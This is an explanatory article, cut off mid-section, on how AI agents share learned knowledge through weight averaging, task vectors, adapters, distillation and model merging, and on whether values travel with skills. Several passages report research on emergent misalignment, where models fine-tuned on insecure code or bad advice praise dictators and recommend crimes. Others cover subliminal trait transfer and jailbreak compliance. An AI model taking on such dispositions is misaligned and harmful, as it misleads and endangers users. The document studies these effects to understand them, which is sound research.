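# Sharing and averaging learned knowledge between AI agents: how values travel with skills

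## What agents can pass on, and where values are stored

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts in them to complete a task. Many current agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text. Engineers can pass on what an agent has learned by copying its network, averaging it with another, training a second network on its answers, or having the agent write down its experience for others to read. They do this to share useful skills, such as repairing software, but the agent's tendencies to prefer, refuse or pursue certain things may also be passed on, even if nobody intends it.

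### Identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and pool what they learn "by averaging their weight changes". A network's weights are the strengths of its connections, and it learns by changing them. Hinton explained the steps in a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy computes how its weights would have to change to absorb its own data. The copies exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average. He estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits.

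Hinton contrasts this with machines that can share only by teaching. If an analog computer learns by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, its knowledge works only on that hardware. A newer machine can acquire the knowledge only by mimicking the older one's outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

The argument depends on the copies being identical, because averaging makes sense only if the weight at a given position does the same job in every copy. Copies of one model meet that condition at the start, and they still meet it later if they all adopt the average before continuing. Two agents that learned separately may not meet it, even if both are good at the same task. The condition also matters for values, because identical copies begin with identical preferences, so the averaging that Hinton describes has to reconcile only the differences that each copy's data adds.

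OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a South Korean commentary, objects that deployed language models do not update their weights while they talk to users. It says they learn mainly while developers work on a new version, and only seem to learn live because they read stored conversation back as text. It adds that data on different servers may require opposite changes to the same weight. The commentary is right about deployment, but Hinton's mechanism still applies in training, where machines that hold identical copies routinely average their updates. The objection about opposite changes is harder to answer, as a small calculation shows.

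### Parameters, task vectors and adapters

In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton corrected an interviewer who supposed that a neural network consists of trillions of lines of code. A few lines specify the learning procedure. The trillions are connection strengths, which nobody writes by hand. These numbers are called parameters or weights. A base model is a trained model that developers turn into several specialised ones by fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of data.

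Take a layer with only nine parameters, in three rows of three, with figures invented for the purpose:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.4, 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Task vector | 0.2, 0.0, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | −0.1, 0.0, −0.2 |

The task vector is the fine-tuned model's parameters minus the base model's. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) that engineers can add task vectors to a model, combine several of them, or subtract them. Their formula is θ_new = θ + λτ, where θ stands for the receiving model's parameters, τ for the task vector and λ for a scaling factor. If the receiver is the base model, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0.5 gives an equal merge of the two models, in which the first parameter is 1.1.

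Now suppose a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on other data, ends with 0.8 in that first position. Its change is −0.2 and the first copy's change is +0.2. Averaging the two copies returns the parameter to 1.0, as though neither had learned anything there.

An adapter stores the change in a more compact form. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base parameters, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the base. In the example, the column (0.2, 0, −0.1) multiplied by the row (1, 0, 2) gives the whole task vector, so six numbers replace nine. The reduction is greater for larger layers. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, an adapter of rank 16 needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. One of the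 two matrices usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so that the adapter has no effect before training. After training, a developer can merge the product into the base weights. The adapter is a small file that anyone can post, download and attach to its base model.

### Three channels

Knowledge can leave an agent as parameters, as outputs or as written text.

When agents share parameters, the receiver gets numbers, which may make up a whole model, an adapter, a task vector or a round of weight changes. Its operators can inspect every number, but no entry in the table above carries a label such as "syntax" or "honesty", so in practice they have to run the resulting model and measure what it does. The two models' parameters can be added or averaged only if the models share an architecture. Even then, the averaged model may perform badly if there is a loss barrier between the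 two, meaning that error rises along the straight line between their parameters.

Sharing outputs requires less of the two models. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's answers, worked reasoning or records of actions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, note that a closed model can be used as the teacher even if it reveals only text. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word requires access to those probabilities and a way to align the two models' vocabularies. The student's developers can read every training example, but they can't tell from the examples how training will change the student's parameters. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that never mention it.

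An agent can pass on written text, such as a memory record, a rule or a skill description. The receiving agent's model reads the text as input at the time of use, and its parameters don't change. A person can read the text, correct one line or delete it. The text's effect depends on the model, so the same rule may produce different behaviour in two agents.

*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) similarly divides agents into those that share outputs, parameters or an explicit graph of knowledge. Luo and colleagues instead sort transfers by whether the knowledge ends up in the model's parameters, in reusable artifacts such as memories, skills and tools, or in the harness, the surrounding program that controls the order of steps, checks and retries. Outputs are not a separate category in that scheme because they are evidence a student learns from, and the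 resulting knowledge is stored elsewhere.

The running example is a coding agent that adapts a repository to a new version of a library. Its first patch is sweeping and breaks something else, so the agent rolls it back, makes a local fix and runs the full tests. The reusable lesson is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits small, test narrowly and then fully, and undo whatever causes a regression. Another agent could acquire this lesson through training, read it in a skill file, or run inside a workflow that enforces it. A reviewer could point to the lesson in the file or the workflow, but if training stored it in the model's parameters, the reviewer would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

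### Skill and value-laden state

Luo and colleagues define an agent's competence as its expected score over a range of tasks, in a given environment with a given resource budget. A skill can then mean any stored part of an agent that raises this score for some class of tasks. Value-laden state is any stored part that shapes what the agent prefers, refuses or pursues. Researchers usually detect it by measuring traits, which are dispositions such as a bias or a tendency to give harmful answers.

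The evaluator determines the score in this definition. Two agents can earn the same score on coding tasks but refuse different coding requests, if the test contains none of those requests.

The two kinds of state overlap. The rule "Keep edits small and undo what breaks" raises the score on repair tasks, but it is also a preference for caution, which may affect quite different work. When part of a skill is knowing what to avoid, copying the skill probably copies some preferences too.

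### Where values sit

Some agents keep their values in a separate component. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, a designer may write a reward function that scores outcomes, and many systems add a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Evolution can also supply the component. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated agents that inherit an evaluation network, which stays fixed for life and guides what a separate action network learns (summarised in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). An engineer who knows which component does the evaluating can at least decide whether to copy it.

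Language models have no such clean boundary. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons" that resemble a critic, and their positions overlap more than chance would predict between models fine-tuned from the same base. But "value" there means the model's expected success on the current problem, which reveals little about what the model would refuse to do.

Preferences in the ordinary sense are spread more widely through a model. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied ten basic human values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including benevolence and power. Using 26,334 real user queries, they separated answers that expressed a given value from answers that did not, then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second group from that in the first. Adding the resulting direction to the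 model's activity made it express the value more, with the strongest effect in the middle layers. The neurons that contribute to these directions lie in many layers, so there is no single block to leave out of a copy. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many models, though not all, represent moral, grammatical and economic "good" in overlapping ways, so an edit aimed at one may disturb another.

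Values can also be stored in written instructions. A system prompt, the text a model reads before a conversation, may tell the model that it values excitement and novelty. Han and colleagues compared the internal effects of such prompts with the values that models expressed unprompted, and found that the two partly overlapped. The component found only with prompts made models more compliant with instructions in general, even in translation tasks and in jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's refusals. A value in a prompt is easy to find and delete, but deleting it does not remove any values stored in the model's parameters.

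### Why selective copying is hard

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, without separating the changes by behaviour, and a single parameter may take part in many behaviours. A disposition can take the same form as an ability. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on highly toxic online comments, and the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Removal worked here because they had made a vector specifically for toxicity. Someone who downloads a coding adapter has no separate vector for any other behaviours that came with the coding skill.

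Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of training on one narrow behaviour changing much else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, that arises on prompts outside the training domain, produces content outside that domain and reflects a genuine change in behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that an aligned model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. Later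 studies show that the effect is real in some models but far from general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced it, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. In that study, apparent rapid recovery from misalignment largely vanished after controlling for the length of the answers.

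Attempts to teach a model a narrow behaviour without also making it broadly misaligned have had mixed results. In a single 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one and that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Three edits to the weights after training failed to remove the misaligned disposition.

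Schreiber and Goldstein got better results by stopping training early. Misalignment appeared late, after models had learned on average 93% of the coding task, so stopping before then kept most of the skill. In two of the seven affected runs, however, the last safe point came at 75% and 87%. Early stopping also has to happen during training, so a receiver who gets only the finished parameters cannot use it unless the sender kept an earlier version.

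### Transfer, distortion and spread

Researchers can find out whether knowledge transfers by testing the receiver on what the sender could do. To find out what the transfer distorts, they need to compare abilities and traits that nobody meant to change, before and after, because a model may keep a skill at full strength while its refusals weaken or a bias grows. To find out what spreads, they need to study populations over many rounds of sharing. A trait that weakens in one transfer may die out, or it may return with each new exchange until every member has it, and an experiment on one sender and one receiver cannot distinguish these outcomes. The insecure-code experiments are evidence about distortion, since a model learned its task and gave worse answers outside it. They don't show what would happen to a hundred other agents that averaged their parameters with that model, trained on its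 answers or read its notes.

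## When the parameters of two agents can be averaged

Two agents can know exactly the same thing and still lose it when an engineer averages their parameters. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight w, and the function relu replaces any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight a and adds the two:

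f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁·x) + a₂·relu(w₂·x)

Agent A has w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1). For x = 3, its first unit produces 3 and its second produces 0, so the output is 3. For x = −2, the first unit produces 0 and the second produces 2, which its output weight of −1 turns into −2. The first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones, so agent A computes f(x) = x.

Agent B has the same two units in the opposite order, with w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), so it also computes f(x) = x. Averaging the two agents' parameters gives zero in all four positions, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

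### Permutation symmetry and the loss barrier

Agents A and B differ only by a permutation, a reordering of their hidden units. Reordering doesn't change what a network computes as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This property is called permutation symmetry. Let W hold a layer's incoming weights, b its constant terms and V its outgoing weights. For any permutation matrix P, replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ gives the same function.

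A layer of n units has n! possible orders, so a network with D such layers has (n!)^D equivalent versions. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10^3498 for three layers of 512 units. Chance determines which version a training run reaches, so two independent runs will almost never reach the same one.

The loss barrier measures the damage from averaging. If L is the loss (the error that training reduces), Θ_A and Θ_B are the two models' parameters and λ is the mixing weight of model B, then

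barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − ½(L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B))

For the two toy agents, the mixed network computes (1 − 2λ)²·x. Its output falls to 0.64x at λ = 0.1 and to zero at λ = 0.5. If the test inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, both agents have a loss of 0 and their midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss barrier along the straight line between their parameters is close to zero. When that barrier is high, a curved path of low loss often still connects the models, but it doesn't help with averaging because every weighted average of the two lies on the straight line.

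### Shared training history

Straight-line averaging commonly works when the models share an early part of their training or when someone has aligned their units afterwards, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). Models fine-tuned from one base share all of the base's training. Each position in the network already has a role when fine-tuning starts, and further training usually changes the weights too little to change that role. Adding or subtracting task vectors relies on these roles staying the same.

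Researchers have measured how much training two networks must share before they can be averaged by copying a partly trained network and training the copies separately, with the data in different orders. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, did this with VGG-16, an image classifier, on the small images of CIFAR-10. Copies that separated after about five epochs, or passes through the training data, could still be averaged at the end of training. Copies that separated earlier had a barrier between them, even though they had started from identical random weights. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work that put the turning point at 3% of training for one CIFAR-10 network and 20% for a larger network trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph dataset.

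Agents trained from a common base cannot always be averaged successfully. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2023 studies. In one, language models without a low-loss straight path between them generalised by different strategies. In the other, the lack of such a path indicated that two models relied on different attributes of the input. A loss barrier between two agents with equal scores may therefore indicate that they reach those scores in different ways.

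The absence of a barrier in loss is weaker evidence, because two models can have almost the same loss but very different traits, as Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity edit showed.

### Git Re-Basin

Independently trained networks have no common starting point, so an engineer has to find the matching units after training. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to do it. The fastest is weight matching, which needs only the two sets of parameters:

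1. Keep model A fixed, and begin with model B's units in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random and hold the order of all other layers fixed.
3. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score multiplies the two units' incoming weights position by position, does the same for their outgoing weights, and adds up the products.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's units to match.
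5. Go through the other layers in the same way, and repeat until no layer changes.
6. Average A with the reordered B.

In the toy example, pairing A's first unit with B's first unit scores (1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = −2, while pairing it with B's second unit scores +2. The existing order totals −4 and the swapped order totals +4, so weight matching swaps B's units. The average is then identical to agent A.

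Larger networks need repeated passes because reordering one layer changes the scores in the layers next to it. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Weight matching always finishes, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it may settle on a poor match. Activation matching instead pairs units that respond alike to the same data. The third method trains the permutation to lower the merged model's loss. It gave the best merges but needed far more computation.

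On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all three methods reduced the barrier to zero. Weight matching also removed the barrier between ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks had many more units in each layer than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

In another experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two models on different data, much as two agents might have different experience. One model saw 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second model saw the reverse. After alignment, the merged model had a lower test loss on the combined data than either parent, though not a higher accuracy. A single model trained on all the data did better than the merged model, and so did averaging the two parents' outputs. In the paper's ethics statement, Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether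 merged models inherit their parents' biases and whether they forget rare examples, but neither can be determined from loss and accuracy on image labels.

Matched units are similar but not identical, so averaging them causes a further problem, which *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) calls variance collapse. If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75. The merged network's internal signals then respond less strongly to differences between inputs. Zhao and colleagues mention a repair from 2023 that reduced the barrier further by rescaling these signals.

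Weight matching fails early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find low-barrier alignments at that stage, and saw them emerge only gradually. Sharma and colleagues then showed that good alignments exist much earlier than the algorithm can find them. In their VGG-16 experiments, weight matching failed before about epoch 80. But when they computed the permutation from the fully trained networks and applied it to earlier checkpoints, the error barrier was 3–8% at every stage, compared with about 70% between unaligned, fully trained networks. Weight matching depends on large weights, which develop late, and it can align the layers nearest the input before the others. Engineers may therefore be unable to find a suitable alignment for half-trained agents until both have finished training.

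### Rescaling and the symmetries of transformers

Sorting the units into the right order may not be enough. For any positive number c, relu(c·z) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weight by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves its contribution unchanged. Zhao and colleagues use this rescaling symmetry to prove that barriers can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose one version of agent A has w = (10, −10) and a = (0.1, −0.1), and another has w = (0.1, −0.1) and a = (10, −10). Both compute f(x) = x, and their units are already in the same order. Their average has w = (5.05, −5.05) and a = (5.05, −5.05), so it outputs about 25.5x. Swapping the units of one version before averaging gives about −24.5x. Replacing 10 with a larger number, and 0.1 with its reciprocal, can make the error arbitrarily large.

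Zhao and colleagues' proof covers only permutations of the last hidden layer, so reordering other layers too might still help. They also show that the barrier between rescaled versions of one solution is bounded if the parameters are bounded. Training normally reaches only a small part of the possible solutions, which may be why such extreme cases rarely appear in practice.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many more symmetries. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and rotating this vector's coordinates throughout the model doesn't change the output. Attention heads, the components that relate one word to another, can appear in any order. Within a head, the query weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if a matching change to the key weights cancels the effect, although some ways of encoding word positions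 restrict this freedom.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align independently trained language models. Earlier learned matching adjusts the alignment of one model by training on the loss of the mixtures. Li and Shen's dual version transforms both models so that they meet in a shared coordinate system. They measured these loss barriers for Pythia, a family of open language models, on Wikipedia text:

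| Method | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely helps the smallest of these models and makes the two larger ones slightly worse. Li and Shen describe the best result, a barrier of 0.18, as near zero. If their loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that barrier multiplies perplexity by about 1.2, while a barrier of 6.28 multiplies it by more than 500. The improvement is very large, but a 20% increase in perplexity is still a loss in performance.

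The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is similar in size, so scale alone does not determine how high the barrier is. The method also requires matching architectures, dimensions and vocabularies. Because the alignment is trained to predict ordinary text, a low barrier doesn't show whether the merged model keeps the refusals or preferences of either original model.

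### Wide networks without permutation

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without any permutation. Researchers had assumed that wide networks merge well because they offer more permutations to choose from. The team widened a ResNet-20 classifier 32 times and averaged independently trained pairs on CIFAR-10. The averaged networks were about 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. For a VGG-11 network 16 times its usual width, the drop was 1.3 points. Random permutations also did little harm. Weight matching gave larger drops on average, of 5.1 and 7.0 points, though results varied considerably between pairs.

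A wider version of the toy network shows how this is possible. Each agent has four units but uses only two. Agent A has w = a = (1, −1, 0, 0), and agent B has w = a = (0, 0, 1, −1). Their average has w = a = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and computes f(x) = 0.5x. The average keeps both agents' units, and its only error is that the output is too small.

Ito and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real wide networks. Each model's weights use relatively few of the available directions and barely respond to the other model's signals. When the two models are averaged equally, each layer halves both contributions, so after L layers the output is (½)^L times the sum of the original outputs, or about a thousandth of that sum in a ten-layer network. Shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor lowers its stated confidence but doesn't change its top answer, so Ito and colleagues multiplied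 the scores by a constant before measuring the loss barrier. This brought the barrier close to zero.

The merged model therefore behaves like an average of the two models' outputs. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the models then used more directions and interfered with each other. The experiments covered only small image datasets and networks far wider than normal, so they are weak evidence that two independently trained language models can be averaged without alignment.

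### Three or more agents

Aligning many networks is harder than aligning two. Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak linear connectivity, in which every pair of networks has a permutation that connects the two, from strong linear connectivity, in which a single permutation of each network connects it with all the others. Averaging three or more agents at once requires the strong form.

To test for strong connectivity, they trained networks A, B and C independently, aligned A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier was much higher than when they aligned A and B directly. It shrank as the networks became wider, so strong connectivity may exist in very wide networks, but the matching algorithms may also fail to find permutations that would work in narrower ones. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026)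 mentions a later method, STE-MM, that searches for permutations suited to several models at once.

Sharma and colleagues found that a permutation that aligned two parent networks also aligned copies that had branched from those parents and trained further, provided the copies branched late enough to stay connected to their own parent. The evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but if the result holds for language models, engineers could align two base models once and reuse the permutation for their fine-tuned descendants. Hinton's identical copies don't need to be aligned, and federated learning avoids the need by restarting every round from shared parameters.

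### Crossover and competing conventions

Researchers who evolve neural networks met the same difficulty much earlier. Many evolutionary algorithms use crossover, which builds a child's genome from parts of two parents' genomes. If the parents arrange the same functions differently, the child may receive two copies of one function and none of another. This is called the competing conventions problem, or the permutation problem.

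A child that takes its first unit from the original two-unit agent A and its second from agent B gets the unit for positive numbers twice, so it computes 2·relu(x). It doubles positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. The opposite cross gives a child that handles only negative numbers. Neither child computes the correct function that both parents computed. Naive crossover could damage what a child pursues in the same way if the genome includes an evaluation function, as it does in Ackley and Littman's simulated agents.

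Uriot and Izzo (2020) note in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* that some researchers gave up crossover and relied on mutation and selection. Their method runs the same inputs through both parent networks, pairs the units whose responses correlate, and then averages the weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the children kept their parents' functions and reached a lower validation loss than either parent. However, some units had no counterpart in the other network, and reordering units can't match a function that only one parent has.

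NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) records the ancestry of each network's genes. As *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* explains, it starts with networks that have no hidden units and adds units and connections over many generations. When a mutation adds a connection, the algorithm gives the connection's gene a number, called a historical marking, which descendants inherit with the gene. Crossover lines up genes with the same number. The child takes each matching gene from either parent and normally takes unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

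Historical markings avoid the heavy computation needed to compare what every unit does, but they record a gene's origin rather than its function. When two lineages evolve the same ability separately, the genes for it usually have different numbers. Genes with the same origin can also come to serve different functions after their lineages separate. The same applies to models fine-tuned from one base. Parameters in the same position share an origin, and merging them relies on their function not having changed much since.

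### Averaging outputs instead

Engineers can avoid alignment by leaving each model intact and averaging the outputs. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) defines output averaging and parameter averaging for classifiers, which give each possible answer a score called a logit. Output averaging runs both models on input x and computes (1 − λ)·ℓ_A(x) + λ·ℓ_B(x), where ℓ stands for the logits and λ is the weight on model B. Parameter averaging runs a single model with parameters (1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B. For the toy agents, whose units are swapped, rescaled or placed side by side, averaging the outputs always returns exactly x.

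Averaging the outputs of ten models of equal size takes ten times the memory and computation of running one, whereas a merged model needs only as much as one, however many models went into it. Models whose outputs are averaged can have different architectures, but they must score the same set of answers. Language models therefore need a common vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies.

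Adding parameter averaging to output averaging can still improve accuracy. Kiss and colleagues aligned pairs of wide ResNet-20 networks and averaged their parameters, giving the second network a weight of only 10%. Accuracy rose by about 0.18 percentage points over the first network. Without alignment it fell slightly, and a move of the same size towards random parameters produced no gain, so the benefit seems to depend on what the second network has learned. Combining parameter and output averaging was more accurate than output averaging alone. The gains are small and come from image classifiers, but they suggest that the two methods capture slightly different information.

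When the models are kept separate, an operator can also see where they disagree. If one coding agent scores a local fix higher and another scores a sweeping rewrite higher, the operator can reduce one agent's share of the combined score or remove that agent. A merged model gives only one set of scores, so the operator can't tell from them which parent a preference came from. Finished patches can't be meaningfully averaged, so an operator with separate models has to combine their scores while the agents write, or choose between the completed patches.

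## What survives when specialised models are merged

Engineers can usually average models fine-tuned from the same base without hitting a loss barrier, so merging a coding model with a medical one normally produces a working model. However, the merged model may keep one of a parent's behaviours at most of its original strength and almost entirely lose another.

### Interpolation and task arithmetic

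Interpolation takes the same weighted average of two models' parameters that defines the loss barrier:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Task arithmetic starts from the base model θ₀ and adds the task vectors of any number of fine-tuned models:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

In the first formula λ is the mixing weight, but in the second it scales all the task vectors. If A and B have the same base, replacing θ_A with θ₀ + τ_A and θ_B with θ₀ + τ_B turns the first formula into θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ_A + λτ_B. An equal merge of two models halves both task vectors, and an average of ten models leaves a tenth of each. Task arithmetic lets engineers choose a larger λ and keep the changes closer to full strength. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding task vectors can produce a model that is good at all the tasks, and sometimes better than models fine-tuned on a single task.

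Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why a common base helps. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, averaging two models' weights produces a model whose loss exceeds their average loss by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between their weights. Models fine-tuned from one base have similar weights, which keeps this amount small. The limit applies only to loss, so it does not guarantee that a trait such as refusal survives.

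### Interference, TIES and DARE

Interference is the damage that task vectors do to one another when they are combined. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) traced it to two causes in *TIES-Merging*. The first is redundancy, because fine-tuning changes many parameters that hardly affect performance. Across eleven tasks, resetting all but the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector left average performance about the same. In a merge, one model's unimportant values shrink another model's important value for the same parameter. The second cause is sign conflict, where fine-tuning raised a parameter in one model and lowered it in another. Sign conflicts appeared even between two models and became more common as the number of models rose to eleven.

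Their method, TIES, deals with both causes:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest values, for example the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. At each position, add up the values that remain in all the task vectors. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. At each position, average only the non-zero values that have the elected sign.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

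Here is an invented example with three task vectors of four numbers each, in which trimming keeps half of each vector:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Task vector B | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Task vector C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| TIES | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

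Plain averaging cuts A's change at position 1 to a third, although B and C barely change that position, while TIES keeps it whole. At position 3, TIES discards B's change of −0.4 because A's and C's changes outweigh it. If that change helped make B refuse certain requests, the merged model loses its contribution. The election also favours models with larger changes, whatever those changes do.

TIES generally scored higher than other merging methods on the tasks the parents were trained for. When Yadav and colleagues tuned both methods on validation data, merged versions of T5-Large, a language model from Google, averaged 76.9 with TIES and 73.3 with task arithmetic. Plain averaging gave 59.6. All three scored well below the separate fine-tuned models, which averaged 88.8, and a single model trained on all the tasks, which averaged 88.1. On the smaller T5-Base, without validation data, TIES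 did worse than task arithmetic, averaging 69.7 against 73.2.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which drops changes at random instead of by size. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.2 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 2.0 otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.2. Each unit in the network adds up many of these changes, and the random errors largely cancel. Two task vectors thinned this way both keep the entry at a given position only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict.

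Even with 90% of the changes dropped, the model's internal representations in every layer kept a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.95 (1 means an identical direction). Leaving out the rescaling usually gave worse results, and the difference grew as the drop rate p rose. A combined method, DARE-TIES, drops entries at random and then elects signs.

### Transferring a reasoning skill

A skill can move between models that have already diverged. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, worked with descendants of Llama-3.1-Base, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Meta trained this base to follow instructions, which produced Llama-3.1-Instruct. Nvidia then trained Llama-3.1-Instruct to reason through hard problems, which produced Nemotron-Nano. Separately, the research institute AI2 trained the original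 base to follow instructions, which produced Tulu3. Horoi and colleagues extracted the reasoning skill from the first branch and added it to the second:

θ_new = θ_Tulu3 + (θ_Nemotron − θ_Instruct)

Tulu3's average score on six difficult reasoning benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 63.3%. Nemotron-Nano scored 69.7%, so the addition closed 84% of the gap between them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Tulu3's score rose from 4.6% to 55.9%. Aligning Tulu3 with Llama-3.1-Instruct before the addition raised the average slightly, to 64.4%. Weight-based alignment left every unit in its existing order, which suggests that these two models had not diverged much. Most of the small gain came from rotating the coordinates of the attention layers.

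The transfer also made Tulu3 much worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about length, format and content, fell from 83.5% to 59.7%, well below Nemotron-Nano's 79.0%. This loss looks like interference, since the source of the skill did not have the weakness. Aligning the models by their activations kept IFEval at 80.1%, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 28.3% to 12.5%. These secondary results come from single runs. The experiment is good evidence that a skill transfers, but weak evidence about any values that came with it, because the benchmarks did not cover refusals or biases.

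### Broad misalignment in merged adapters

Nvidia trained Nemotron-Nano's reasoning skill deliberately, but fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that nobody trained for. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied what merging does to such behaviour in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used four adapters that other researchers had released for studying emergent misalignment. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice.

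Each adapter produces two kinds of harm. The narrow harm is the bad advice in its own field that its training data taught. The broad harm is misaligned answers to general questions, such as those about boredom, gender roles or ruling the world. Zhou and Rodolà tested broad harm with eight general questions and narrow harm with versions of those questions set in a hospital or in finance, so that the two tests differed only in subject. Another language model judged the answers, counting an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but its alignment score fell below a threshold.

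They merged each adapter with a partner by interpolation:

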